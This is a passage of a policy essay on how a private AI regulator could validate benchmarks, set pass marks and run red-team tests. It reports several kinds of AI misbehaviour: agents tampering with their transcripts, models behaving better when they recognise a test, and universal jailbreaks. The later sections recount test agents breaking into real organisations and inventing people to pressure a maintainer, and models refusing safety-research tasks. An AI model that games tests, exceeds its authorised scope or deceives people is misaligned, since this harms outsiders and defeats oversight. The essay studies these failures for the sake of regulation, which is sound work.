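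People and AI readers also need the same written definition of what they are looking for. METR's final search found that at least 20 per cent of agents showed clear interest in tampering with their transcripts. Earlier searches found about 50 per cent, but they used looser criteria and counted some other kinds of cheating. A regulator that changed its definition between two inspections could mistake the difference in results for an improvement in the company's conduct.

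A finding should lapse when the model version, settings or tools it depends on change materially, but the regulator has to notice the change first. Brundage and colleagues suggest checking more often what changes faster, by reviewing management yearly, holding further reviews after major releases and monitoring daily behaviour automatically. To detect undeclared changes, the regulator can regularly put a fixed set of questions to the public version and compare the pattern of answers with that of the version it examined.

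There is no agreement yet on what counts as a material change. A regulator would never finish its work if it had to redo a finding after every small update, but it would miss a dangerous new tool added to an existing model if it redid findings only for new models. It can check its rule by repeating the original tests after a random selection of updates that the rule treats as minor, and tighten the rule if the results often change.

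## Choosing benchmarks and setting pass marks

Repeating the same tests after every update is practical only if they are cheap and stay the same between runs. A benchmark can be both. Adding a pass mark turns it into a requirement that a company either meets or fails. The regulator should take the steps in this order:

1. Name the harm or ability. "Unauthorised payments caused by instructions hidden in invoices" is specific enough to test, but "safety" isn't.
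2. Choose tasks that stand for it. Include harmless tasks that resemble the harmful ones, so that a system cannot pass by refusing everything.
3. Fix the test software, the tools the system may use and the computing effort it may spend.
4. Set the pass mark before anyone sees a score. A regulator that waits will be tempted to put the mark just below its largest client's result.
5. Run the test and keep every answer.
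6. Report the score with its margin of error.
7. Retire the test when it no longer separates sound systems from faulty ones.

### China's question banks

The clearest example of a pass mark for AI comes from the Chinese government. TC260, China's national committee for cybersecurity standards, published the first version in *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024). Its successor, the Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025) (GB/T 45654-2025), took effect on 1 November 2025.

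The current standard names 31 risks. Eight mainly concern political and social content, starting with incitement to subvert state power, and nine concern discrimination. The rest include breaches of privacy and copyright. A private regulator in a democracy would not want to copy the political censorship, but it can learn from how the test works.

The developer builds three banks of questions. The first has at least 2,000 questions covering all 31 risks. The second has at least 500 that the model must refuse to answer, and the third has at least 500 that it must not refuse, on neighbouring subjects such as Chinese history, ethnicity and gender. Testers draw at least 1,000 questions from the first bank and at least 300 from each of the others. To pass, the model must keep at least 90 per cent of its answers to the first set free of all the listed risks, refuse at least 95 per cent of the forbidden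 questions, and refuse no more than 5 per cent of the permitted ones. The limit on refusing permitted questions is the best feature of the design, because a model that refused everything would fail.

The 90 per cent mark is in the main requirements, but the two refusal marks are only in an appendix of reference methods. *China's GenAI Content Security Standard*, Bit Wise's explainer on the 2024 draft, says that the standard is a recommendation and not legally binding, but that provincial regulators often demand higher scores than it sets. NetEase, a technology company that sells compliance services, advised developers to show a refusal rate of at least 97 per cent. Companies therefore have to learn the real pass mark from consultants, and a private regulator that worked this way would struggle to defend its decisions in a dispute.

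Developers also run these tests themselves. They may hire an outside agency, but industry insiders told Bit Wise that almost none did. The authorities run their own tests before they approve a model. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to define their own measures instead of validating an approach the company has chosen. A company that writes its own test questions has a reason to make them easy. Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and DeepSeek were also among the companies that helped write the standard.

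A model can pass on its overall score while failing completely on one risk. The bank of forbidden questions needs only 20 for each of the 17 political and discrimination risks. Suppose a model answers all 20 questions about one kind of discrimination and correctly refuses the other 480 in a bank of 500. A test of 300 questions drawn from that bank would include 12 of those 20 on average, so the model would score 96 per cent on average and pass about 95 per cent of the time. A regulator can prevent this by setting a separate minimum score for each risk and including enough questions on each to make that minimum meaningful.

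### What 300 questions can show

A model passes the first refusal test if it refuses at least 285 of 300 forbidden questions, so it can make up to 15 mistakes. If r is the share of all such questions that it would refuse, its chance of passing is:

**P(pass) = sum over k from 0 to 15 of C(300, k) × (1 − r)^k × r^(300 − k)**

C(300, k) is the number of ways to choose which k questions the model gets wrong. A model whose true refusal rate is 94 per cent makes 18 mistakes on average and should fail, but it will pass by luck about 28 per cent of the time. If its developer can take the test three times with fresh questions and report only the best result, the chance of at least one pass rises to about 63 per cent. A model whose true refusal rate is exactly 95 per cent meets the requirement but will fail 43 per cent of the time.

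The regulator can add a safety margin by raising the pass mark above the rate it wants. The table shows each model's chance of passing under the Chinese mark and under two stricter tests.

| True refusal rate | At least 285 of 300 | At least 292 of 300 | At least 962 of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 94% | 28% | Under 1% | Under 1% |
| 95% | 57% | 3% | 4% |
| 96% | 85% | 15% | 41% |
| 97% | 98% | 45% | 94% |
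| 98% | Over 99% | 85% | Over 99% |

A pass mark of 292 correct refusals, or 97.3 per cent, excludes nearly all models that refuse 95 per cent or less. But it also excludes more than half of those that refuse 97 per cent, even though they comfortably meet the standard. NetEase's advice to aim for 97 per cent is close to this stricter mark.

A larger sample keeps out the bad models without failing so many good ones. The regulator picks a refusal rate that should fail, r₀, and a higher one that should pass, r₁. For a 5 per cent chance of error in each direction, it needs roughly:

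**n = [1.645 × (√(r₀(1 − r₀)) + √(r₁(1 − r₁))) ÷ (r₁ − r₀)]²**

A benchmark needs about 1,020 questions to distinguish 95 per cent from 97 per cent, and about 4,600 to distinguish 95 from 96. At two minutes each, one person would take about 33 hours to mark 1,000 answers by hand, which is a small burden compared with delaying the launch of a sound product.

### A private scheme with relative grades

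MLCommons, an industry consortium that runs computing benchmarks, offers a private scheme for grading chatbots. *AILuminate* (2025) describes its first full version, which covers 12 kinds of hazard, including violent crime, defamation and suicide. Each hazard has 1,000 practice prompts and 1,000 official ones, drawn at random from the same pool. MLCommons keeps the official set secret. It grades a chatbot on each hazard as well as overall, so a company cannot hide a bad result on one hazard in a good average.

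With 12,000 official prompts, luck matters much less. If a chatbot gives harmful answers to 1 per cent of them, the 95 per cent confidence interval for its rate of harmful answers is roughly 0.8 to 1.2 per cent.

The grades mostly compare the chatbot with a reference system, the worse of the two best-scoring small models with openly available weights. A "Very Good" chatbot gives at most half as many harmful answers as the reference, and a "Poor" one gives at least three times as many. Only the top grade, "Excellent", has a fixed mark, of no more than 0.1 per cent harmful answers. A relative standard rises as technology improves, without anyone renegotiating it. But a buyer cannot tell from it how often a chatbot will do harm, and it would not suit a government that had set a maximum rate.

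The scheme's main weakness is its marking. A group of AI models judges every answer, and MLCommons tuned them to miss as few harmful ones as possible, so they wrongly flag many harmless ones. *AILuminate* acknowledges that the resulting margin of error can span more than one grade, but argues that the bias largely cancels out because it affects the reference system too. It cancels only partly, and what remains favours the worse of the two systems. Suppose the markers catch every harmful answer and wrongly flag 1 per cent of the others. A reference system that gives harmful answers 2 per cent of the time will score about 3 per cent, and a chatbot that gives them 7 per cent of the time will score about 7.9. The true ratio is 3.5, which is "Poor", but the measured ratio is 2.7, which is "Fair". The error also puts the top grade out of reach, because even a perfect chatbot would miss "Excellent"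 if the markers wrongly flagged 0.2 per cent of its answers.

A regulator can correct for this if people have marked a random sample of the same answers. If s is the share of harmful answers the markers catch and f is the share of harmless ones they wrongly flag, then:

**true rate = (measured rate − f) ÷ (s − f)**

In the example, (7.93 − 1) ÷ (100 − 1) gives the true 7 per cent. The correction is only as accurate as the estimates of s and f, and because harmful answers are rare, a regulator may need a large sample to estimate s.

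AILuminate has no equivalent of China's limit on refusing permitted questions, so a chatbot that refused every prompt would qualify for an "Excellent". MLCommons's rules instead forbid developers to tune a system to refuse the tested topics selectively, and MLCommons can permanently ban a system for violations. Measuring excessive refusal, as the Chinese standard does, is more reliable than forbidding it. Unlike the Chinese marks, MLCommons's rules also cover how companies use the result. The system a company advertises must have the same instructions, weights and safety features as the one tested, and a company that quotes its grade must state the language, the benchmark version and the date it looked up the result.

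Neither scheme's standard test includes skilled attackers. Several leading models earned a "Good" or "Very Good" from AILuminate under normal use, but Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that every model tested was less safe when the prompts were deliberate attacks. MLCommons has drafted a benchmark to measure this drop. Models that pass a test on a fixed set of ordinary prompts therefore still need red-teaming.

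### Faulty questions

Even benchmarks that experts have checked can contain many bad questions. SWE-bench Verified tests whether an AI system can fix real faults in open-source software. OpenAI created it in 2024 by having three engineers review each of 1,699 problems and keeping 500. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reported an audit of the 138 problems that one of its models often failed. At least six engineers examined each problem, and 59.4 per cent of the problems were flawed. The test for one problem accepted only solutions that used a particular function name, which the problem description never mentioned.

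The figure of 59.4 per cent applies only to the audited problems. It amounts to 82 problems, or at least 16 per cent of the 500 in the whole benchmark. If models could solve those 82 only by luck or by already knowing the answer, the highest honest score would be about 84 per cent. The best models had already reached 80.9 per cent, so much of their shortfall from 100 per cent was due to flaws in the test.

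OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, and later audited it too. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automatic filter flagged 286 of the benchmark's 731 public tasks as suspicious. AI agents, with a researcher making the final decision, judged 200 of those to be broken, while a separate review by five engineers per task put the number at 249. OpenAI estimated that about 30 per cent of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation. The best model by then had scored 80.3 per cent. If 30 per cent of the tasks were broken, at least one in eight of that model's passes came on a broken task.

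The mathematics benchmark FrontierMath had similar trouble. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had found fatal errors in about a third of the problems. A month later, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* introduced a corrected set of 338 problems after an update that dealt with errors in 42 per cent of them.

These three benchmarks measure ability, and nobody has published a comparable audit of China's question banks. But even a much lower error rate would make a pass mark of 95 per cent unreliable. If one in 20 of the questions marked as forbidden were really harmless, a faultless model would answer those questions, score 95 per cent on average and fail 43 per cent of the time.

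### Test questions in the training data

OpenAI also found that models had seen parts of SWE-bench Verified before being tested on it. It had GPT-5 question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, over up to 15 turns to find out what they remembered. Each could reproduce details of some problems or their official solutions, and Google's Gemini 3 Flash needed only a problem's identification number to do so. Another AI model checked that GPT-5's questions had not given the answers away.

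This kind of exposure, called contamination, can happen without any intent to cheat, because the problems came from public websites that developers also use to train their models. Contamination alone does not show how much of a score is due to memory. The best clue in OpenAI's audit is that GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the auditors considered almost impossible. In one of them, the model's written reasoning mentioned a detail from the software's later release notes, and it needed that detail to pass the test.

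A company can also contaminate a safety test by following the rules. The Chinese standard suggests that developers use a bank of risky questions to improve a model and then test it again. If those questions overlap with those in the official assessment, the result will show only that the model has learned to handle those particular questions. The regulator should hold its own questions, or at least require the company to keep separate banks for training and testing.

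### One model, two scores

The software around a model can affect its score as much as the model does. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar games whose rules an AI system has to work out for itself. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that OpenAI's newest model at the time scored 62.7 per cent with the standard test software, which let it carry forward notes it selected. It scored 99.9 per cent with software that preserved its reasoning between requests and condensed long conversations. The second test also cost less, at about $19,000 against $26,000.

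The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including its own, compared Astra's score of 99.9 per cent with 7.8 per cent for an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-5.6 Sol had used the standard software, so the two scores came from different tests. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had shown that summer that GPT-5.6 Sol also scored much higher with changed software.

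Both of Astra's scores are valid, and a regulator should choose between them based on what it wants to know. To compare companies, it should run every model with the same software. To find out whether a model has a dangerous ability, it should use the best set-up a capable criminal could build, because criminals will not limit themselves to the standard one. To judge a finished product, it should test the model with the product's own software. If a rule required extra safeguards above a score of 80 per cent but did not specify how to run the test, a developer in Astra's position could choose whether the rule applied.

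### When the model recognises the test

Some models behave better when they recognise a test, which can make a pass mark worthless. Suppose a model recognises 85 per cent of the forbidden questions as test questions and refuses all of those, but only 70 per cent of the ones it takes to be real. It will score 95.5 per cent and pass, yet it will answer 30 per cent of the forbidden questions that real users ask.

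The regulator therefore needs test questions that look like real ones. MLCommons had 15 volunteers each check 30 to 50 prompts for realism, but a prompt that looks natural to a volunteer may still look artificial to a model. The regulator can check this more directly by mixing 200 test questions with 200 real ones and asking the model which are which. If it sorts 80 per cent correctly, the test is too easy to recognise. Poor sorting is weaker evidence that the questions look real, because a model that hides its behaviour in tests might hide this ability too.

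A private regulator with access to a company's logs can use real conversations, which MLCommons could not do for privacy reasons. It can remove the personal details from real requests and run those requests through the system again. It can also have people mark a random sample of the system's past answers to users. If 95 per cent of the refusals in the test were correct but only 70 per cent of those in the logs were, the regulator should rely on the figure from the logs.

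### Whether scores predict harm

A test without faulty questions, contamination or recognition can still measure something that has little to do with harm. Developers often use written biology questions to judge whether a model could help someone make a dangerous pathogen. But a good written answer may not help a beginner in a laboratory, where much of the difficulty is in handling cells and equipment.

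Hong and colleagues tested this in a randomised trial reported in February 2026. They assigned 153 novices to do laboratory work either with help from AI models or with only the internet. Of the 77 novices with AI, 4 (5.2 per cent) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent).

AI may still make a difference despite this result. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference runs from about 10 percentage points worse with AI to about 7 points better, which would double the completion rate. The researchers would have needed about 320 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a doubling. The trial also used models from mid-2025, and developers have since released much stronger ones.

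The trial is a good reason not to read a benchmark score as a probability of harm, but it doesn't prove that today's models are safe. A high score is a good reason to run a slower and more expensive test, and a low score can justify skipping that test if the regulator has used software that brings out the model's full ability.

### Validating a benchmark

A regulator can begin by checking a random sample of a benchmark's questions. Several experts should answer each one without seeing the official answer. The sample must include questions that models usually get right, since models can pass a faulty test that accepts wrong answers. OpenAI's first audit covered only problems that its model often failed, so it was unlikely to find such tests. In its second audit, engineers judged that the main fault in 9.4 per cent of the tasks was weak tests that let incomplete work pass. If experts check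 60 random questions and find no faults, the regulator can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than 5 per cent of the benchmark's questions are faulty.

Comparing scores on public and secret questions is a good way to detect contamination, but only if there are enough of both. AILuminate has 12,000 of each, so if a chatbot gives harmful answers to about 1 per cent, a gap of 0.3 percentage points is probably real. With 300 of each and a failure rate of about 5 per cent, a gap smaller than 3.5 points could easily be due to chance.

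A second laboratory should then repeat the test using only the written instructions. If its result differs by more than chance allows, the instructions have probably left out something important, such as a software setting. The regulator should also run the benchmark on a system with a deliberate fault, such as a model whose safety training has been partly undone, and retire the test if that system passes. It need not retire a test just because every company passes. A benchmark for ranking models becomes useless when they all score near the top, but a safety test can still be worth keeping, just as a brake test is when every car passes it.

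The most important check is to compare benchmark scores with harm in real use. The regulator can record each system's score at the start of the year, then have people who don't know the scores count its harmful answers per million real conversations by the end of the year. Systems with better scores should do less harm. With ten systems, the correlation between the rankings by score and by harm would have to be about 0.65 or higher to be statistically significant at the usual threshold. Nobody has published such a comparison for the Chinese marks or for AILuminate's grades, so both are still reasonable guesses about what predicts harm.

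### Published or secret questions

Anyone can check a published test. OpenAI could find the faults in SWE-bench Verified because its problems and solutions were public, but this also meant that models had learned some of them. Keeping questions secret makes a test harder to game but also hides its mistakes. FrontierMath's problems are unpublished, so outsiders had little chance of finding the errors that its owner eventually corrected. MLCommons keeps its official prompts and the details of its marking models secret to stop developers from using the markers as a filter to get a perfect score. This is sensible, but it means a company with a bad grade has to take the marking largely on trust.

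A regulator that relies on a benchmark being secret should also ask who has already seen the questions. Epoch AI, for example, states that OpenAI supports the FrontierMath project. Before using a benchmark to judge a supporter's models, a regulator would want to know what access that supporter has to it.

A private regulator can get most of the benefits of both publishing a test and keeping it secret. It should publish the definition of the harm, the scoring rule, the pass mark and a sample of questions. It should keep the questions in current use secret and release them once it retires them. An independent reviewer, chosen by the licensing authority, should be able to see everything. A company that fails should be able to have that reviewer re-mark its answers.

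A regulator that replaced a quarter of a 1,000-question bank every three months would have to write and check 1,000 new questions a year. New questions may also be easier or harder than the old ones, so a company could pass in June with a system that would have failed in March. China's question banks, which developers must update at least monthly, have the same problem. School examiners usually keep some questions the same from one test to the next and use them to adjust for difficulty. Those repeated questions need the most protection, because if they leak, every system will appear to improve and the regulator will conclude that its new questions are too hard.

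## Running a red-team test

Red-team testers change their approach according to how the system responds, as a real attacker would, so they can find faults that nobody thought to test for in a benchmark, which puts the same questions to every system. But the result depends heavily on who the testers are, how long they have and what the company lets them use. A team may find nothing only because it had just two days. A private regulator should therefore set these conditions in a written protocol before the test starts.

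### The protocol

| Step | Who should decide | How a company could tilt the result |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Agree the threat and the scope | The regulator, after hearing the company | Exclude the riskiest feature, or assume a feeble attacker |
| 2. Choose the testers | The regulator | Press for a friendly firm, or one that lacks the right expertise |
| 3. Fix the access and the safeguards | The regulator | Supply a version that differs from the one on sale |
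| 4. Set the effort budget and stopping rule | The regulator, on the testers' advice | Hand the system over late, or end the test while the results look good |
| 5. Grade the severity of each fault | Two graders from outside the company | Argue that every finding is unrealistic |
| 6. Report privately | The testers write, and the regulator sets the deadline for replies | Dispute the wording until after the launch |
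| 7. Retest the repair | The regulator | Block only the exact attacks in the report |
| 8. Publish | The regulator | Cut the test's limitations and keep its reassuring conclusion |

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by frontier developers, calls the work behind the first step threat modelling, which means anticipating who might use AI to cause harm and how. For the payment agent, the threat might be an outsider who has no password but can send invoices and wants the agent to pay out more than $1,000. The scope would be a copy of the agent and its controls, with a simulated bank. The regulator should listen to the company's engineers, who know the system best, but publish every exclusion from the scope that they ask for and the reason for it.

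The payment test needs people who understand fraud and accounting software as well as language models. Few firms have all the expertise needed, so Brundage and colleagues suggest using subcontractors or consortia to fill the gaps. In September 2026, more than 200 researchers and evaluators signed a letter on standards for independent testing. They want developers to admit several evaluation groups and give each group the same access as the company's own safety staff, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*.

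"Safeguards off" can mean two things. A developer can remove the classifiers, which are filters that detect and block dangerous requests, but leave the model's safety training in place. Or it can supply a "helpful-only" model, which lacks that training too. Tests without safeguards measure what the model could do for someone who got past them, while tests of the finished product measure what a customer can get from it. For a serious threat, the regulator needs both kinds of test and should record which version of the model produced each result.

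The regulator should set the budget in expert hours and computing as well as days, and start counting the days only once the testers' access works. Testers should normally use the whole budget even after they find a serious fault, because the first fault may not be the worst. For automated tests that run many times, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has released a tool called optstop, which keeps testing where the results are uncertain and stops where the estimates are precise or stable enough. The regulator has to write down the stopping rule before testing starts, or the company can press for a halt when it suits the company.

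The severity scale also has to be set before the test. A fault in the payment agent might be critical if any outsider could use it repeatedly to move money, serious if it worked rarely or required inside knowledge, and minor if it exposed information but moved no money. The company should have a fixed period, such as ten working days, to correct factual errors in the draft report. The published version should give the test conditions, the number of faults in each grade and the retest results, but not enough detail for anyone to repeat an attack.

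### What current tests look like

UK AISI's test of GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model, shows why the timetable needs to set aside time for the retest. The Decoder reports that the testers took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak, a single method that got past the safeguards on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had flagged. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but UK AISI could not verify how well the final version worked.

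A model may also refuse the task that testers give it. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested whether four frontier models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants in an AI laboratory. They confirmed no cases of sabotage. But Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 often refused the work, and a refusal provides little evidence of what a model would do if it accepted.

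Some published assessments involve no attack. METR (2026) reviewed an unredacted copy of Anthropic's report on the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 would commit sabotage. METR also used public documents and its own measurements of the model's abilities, which it had not made specifically for the review. In a separate review of Anthropic's claims about the risks of automated research, METR agreed with the conclusion but judged the evidence inadequate to establish it. A pass or fail verdict would have hidden that distinction. A regulator could easily copy METR's practice of including an appendix that lists the differences between successive versions of a review.

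Commercial testers work fast. Irregular, an Israeli company that tests models for several leading developers, has about 45 employees, according to The Indian Express' *How do you safely test ‘superhuman’ AI models?*. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* describes thousands of simulations or more before a model's release, with a typical turnaround of 48 to 72 hours. This schedule leaves little time to check the test environment.

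### Licensing testers for biological weapons risk

Developers currently decide whether to hire outside red teams. Hadfield and Clark's proposal on biological weapons would require every frontier developer to hire a licensed red team, whether or not the developer publishes its models' weights.

To get a licence, a firm would have to show that its work justified high confidence that "state-of-the-art" attacks on a model would not raise the "baseline" ability of non-state actors to produce certain toxins. Hadfield and Clark would have an expert group inside the licensing authority define these two terms.

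The experts would have a lot to settle. "Baseline" implies a comparison with what the same people could do without the model, which requires something like the laboratory trial with novices. "State-of-the-art" means that the standard rises whenever someone invents a better attack, so a firm that meets it could later fall short without changing anything. The list of toxins is also a problem, because Hadfield and Clark refer to categories A, B and C of the US Centers for Disease Control, which are mostly pathogens, such as the bacteria that cause anthrax and plague. Taken literally, a principle about toxins would leave out most of the list.

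Users run models with published weights on their own computers, where the developer cannot enforce any filter. A red team would therefore have to test such a model with its safeguards removed, and could report high confidence only if the model lacked the dangerous ability altogether. The same principle would be much stricter for open models than for closed ones. The government should decide whether it wants that, since the choice is political as well as technical.

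Hadfield and Clark expect a licensing regime to attract the money that testers need, either as donations to non-profits such as METR and Apollo Research or as investment in new companies. Some commercial demand already exists. In 2023, Anthropic hired the consulting firm Gryphon Scientific to examine how its systems could help someone build biological weapons.

### What "high confidence" could mean

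The expert group could define confidence by the effort an attacker would need. For certain kinds of malicious request, UK AISI found a 40-fold difference in the expert effort needed to jailbreak two models released six months apart. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), by the research organisation FAR.AI, compares four leading models by the estimated cost of reliably getting each to help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. The costs differed more than a hundredfold. FAR.AI found universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol below an estimated $14,000.

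A regulator could set a minimum cost for a successful attack and raise it over time. But the measure covers only the attacks the testers tried, and a cheaper one may exist.

The hours a team spends without success also set a limit on what it can claim. If the team has a constant chance of breaking in each hour, the rule of three applies to hours as it does to trials. After T hours without a success, the regulator can say with 95 per cent confidence that:

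**average effort needed to break in > T/3**

A team that fails for 300 hours has therefore shown only that an equally skilled attacker would need more than 100 hours on average. If criminals of the same skill spent a combined 1,000 hours, they might still succeed about ten times. Assuming a constant chance of success per hour is a simplification, since testers try their best ideas first but also learn as they go.

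Alternatively, the group could ask how likely it is that the model has a weakness nobody found. Let p be the chance of a weakness before the test, s the share of weak models in which one team would find it, and k the number of teams that search independently and find nothing. Then:

**chance of a hidden weakness = p(1 − s)^k ÷ [p(1 − s)^k + 1 − p]**

Suppose earlier tests found a weakness in 90 per cent of similar models, and a team typically has an 80 per cent chance of finding a weakness if there is one. If one team finds nothing, the chance of a hidden weakness is still 64 per cent. It falls to 26 per cent after two teams find nothing, 7 per cent after three and just over 1 per cent after four. An expert group that defined high confidence as 95 per cent would need four teams. If only half of similar models had a weakness, two teams would be enough. However, four teams with the same training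 and favourite methods may provide little more evidence than one.

### Estimating the faults nobody found

When teams find faults, the overlap between their lists gives a rough estimate of how many remain. Ecologists use this method to count fish. They catch some, mark them and put them back, then see what share of the next catch has marks.

Suppose team A finds 20 faults and team B, working separately, finds 15, of which 10 are also on A's list. Team B found half of A's faults. If it found half of all faults, its 15 must be half of 30:

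**estimated total = A's faults × B's faults ÷ shared faults = 20 × 15 ÷ 10 = 30**

The two teams found 25 different faults between them, so about 5 remain unseen. With numbers this small, chance has a large effect on the estimate. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the total number of faults runs from the 25 already found to about 36.

The estimate is too low when both teams search in the same places, because that increases the overlap. Suppose the system has 60 faults. Twenty are easy to find, and team A finds 80 per cent of them and team B 60 per cent. The other 40 are in obscure parts of the system, where A finds 10 per cent and B 7.5 per cent. On average, A will find 20 faults, B will find 15 and they will share about 10, as before. The formula still gives a total of 30, which implies that the teams missed 5 faults, but they actually missed about 35.

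The estimate can also be too high if the regulator sends the teams to different parts of the system, because they will find few of the same faults. The regulator should give both teams the same scope and version, keep them from talking to each other, and stop the company from fixing the faults team A finds until team B has finished. It also needs a rule for deciding when two findings are the same fault, which is difficult for language models because many different prompts may exploit one weakness. It is safest to treat the result as a minimum. A high figure means the product isn't ready, but a low one is only weak reassurance.

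### Tests that harmed outsiders

A red-team test that harms people who never agreed to take part has failed as a safety tool, however much the testers learn from it. The Hugging Face attack was such a failure. *Creator of Test That OpenAI Models Tried to Cheat Sounds Alarm*, by Doan and Anderson, reports that the developers of the benchmark behind the attack had expected models to cheat and had built a way to detect it. In earlier cases, however, the models had cheated only inside the test environment.

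The attack led other developers to check their own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that a search of 141,006 test runs found six in which Claude models had broken into a total of three real organisations. The models were doing exercises, hosted by Irregular, in which they had to retrieve hidden information from a fictional target. Anthropic's instructions said there was no internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies meant that there was.

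In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. Each time, it identified the system as real and continued. Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems, after reasoning its way to the false conclusion that it was still in a simulation. An internal research model broke into a third organisation but stopped when it concluded that the target was real. Anthropic sees this pattern as a possible sign of progress, but rightly warns that three uncontrolled cases cannot establish it.

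The first two victims Anthropic reached had not noticed anything. In August, while assembling transcripts for METR, Anthropic came across a set that its first search had missed and found a fourth incident, from January. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts.

OpenAI and Meta have also confirmed that their models broke into real systems during Irregular's tests. Martin (2026) reports in *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* that Irregular declined to say whether other clients were affected. Irregular traces the publicly disclosed problem to a single test scenario, but Anthropic says that each of its three incidents involved a different scenario. A regulator would need Irregular's configuration records to reconcile the two accounts.

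UK AISI had a different failure in the same month. Its *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of a cyber exercise, with internet access deliberately on and the developers' cyber classifiers off. Across 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. This happened in 9 of Mythos 5's 43 attempts at the exercise and 1 of GPT-5.6 Sol's 35. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented people to press the project's maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. UK AISI found no resulting harm, but acknowledges that in several cases only human vigilance prevented it.

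### Containment, authorisation and liability

Occasional checks of the records will not prevent such incidents. A random sample would have needed about 55,000 of the 141,006 runs to have a 95 per cent chance of including even one of Anthropic's six. Irregular adds that automatic monitors struggle with these tests because the logs are full of attacks that the model is supposed to make. The contract therefore has to require controls that work before and during the test.

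| Term | What the contract should require | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation | Testers try every route to the internet before the first run, and close those the test does not need | Anthropic and Irregular did not know that the machines had access |
| Names | Testers check before each run that no real organisation shares a target's name | Irregular's initial check missed a little-known website |
| Instructions | The agent receives a list of what it may attack and how it may use the internet | UK AISI named out-of-scope systems but set no rules for internet use |
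| Solvable tasks | Testers confirm that the intended solution works | In some UK AISI runs, faulty instructions led the agent to believe that it had to exceed the scope |
| Live monitoring | Software can block an out-of-scope action as it happens | UK AISI's general security monitoring raised the alarm on the fourth day |
| Notification | Testers tell the developer, the regulator and any victims within a fixed time | UK AISI found the activity on 28 July and told OpenAI on 3 August |

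SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* proposes that contracts also require testers to record the configuration behind every run, so that if they discover a fault months later, each client can find out whether it affected their test. These records would also help a regulator decide which old results to withdraw.

A developer can authorise attacks only on systems it controls, but the people who approve a test may not know what it can reach. OpenAI (2026) promised to review how it agrees the scope of outside tests, assesses requests for internet access or weaker safeguards, and sets rules for credentials and for stopping a test. The regulator should require a named person at the developer and another at the testing firm to approve each of these points in writing. It should also require a new approval for each new model. UK AISI had accepted the risk of open internet access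 with earlier models and admits that it did not revisit the decision quickly enough.

The companies' reports contain much less about liability. Anthropic says it is approaching the fixes as if it alone were responsible, but that commits it only to making repairs, not to compensating anyone. The regulator could make the developer and the testing firm each liable to outsiders for the full loss and let them divide the cost between themselves. A victim would then not have to prove which firm left the connection open. Both firms would need insurance, and a regulator that insisted on internet access should expect to bear part of the cost. Brundage and colleagues recommend legal protection for testers who act in good faith and follow best practice, as long as it leaves no gap in liability, which in cases like these means that someone else must pay the victim.

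Strict containment can make a test less realistic. Irregular argues that some tests need controlled internet access because real attackers use the internet. But a closed test can still find dangerous behaviour. In September, UK AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra had carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks in simulations, this time with no real targets. It did so more often than OpenAI's earlier models. Some models may behave differently if they recognise the simulation, so a regulator may occasionally need a more open test. It should have to justify each one, as UK AISI now does. An accident can also make a regulator lose the ability to run these tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says the company halted external cyber evaluations after its incidents.

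### Validating a red team

The licensing authority can test a red-team firm with seeded faults, in this case safeguards that a separate group has secretly weakened. When the test covers biological risk, the safeguards can protect a harmless secret, such as the recipe for an imaginary substance, so that nobody has to handle dangerous information.

If the firm finds 16 of 20 planted weaknesses, its measured sensitivity is 80 per cent, but the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 56 to 94 per cent. In the earlier example, 95 per cent confidence required four independent teams with a sensitivity of 80 per cent, but it would require seven if their sensitivity were 56 per cent. Planted weaknesses may also be easier to find than real ones, in which case even seven teams would be too few.

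The authority should also have a second firm recheck some of the tests. If the second firm finds a critical fault that the first one missed, the authority should find out why. The first firm may have lacked a skill, in which case it can hire someone who has it, or it may have spent its time on the parts of the product that the company wanted it to examine.

The last check is to compare the firm's findings with the faults reported after release. The firm should record in advance how many faults it thinks it missed. If it estimated 5, and customers and outside researchers report 9 serious ones within six months, the estimate was too low. The authority should count only faults that were within the test's scope and present during the test, because later updates may have introduced others. A lack of reports in those six months is weaker evidence about the estimate, since criminals who find a fault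 have good reason to keep it secret.

The authority can check a red team's findings by watching for jailbreaks after release, without waiting for a biological attack. If a firm reports that it found no way past a model's biological safeguards in 300 hours of work, and a hobbyist publishes one a week after release, the firm missed something it should have found, even if nobody ever uses it to make a weapon.

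## Using hardware controls

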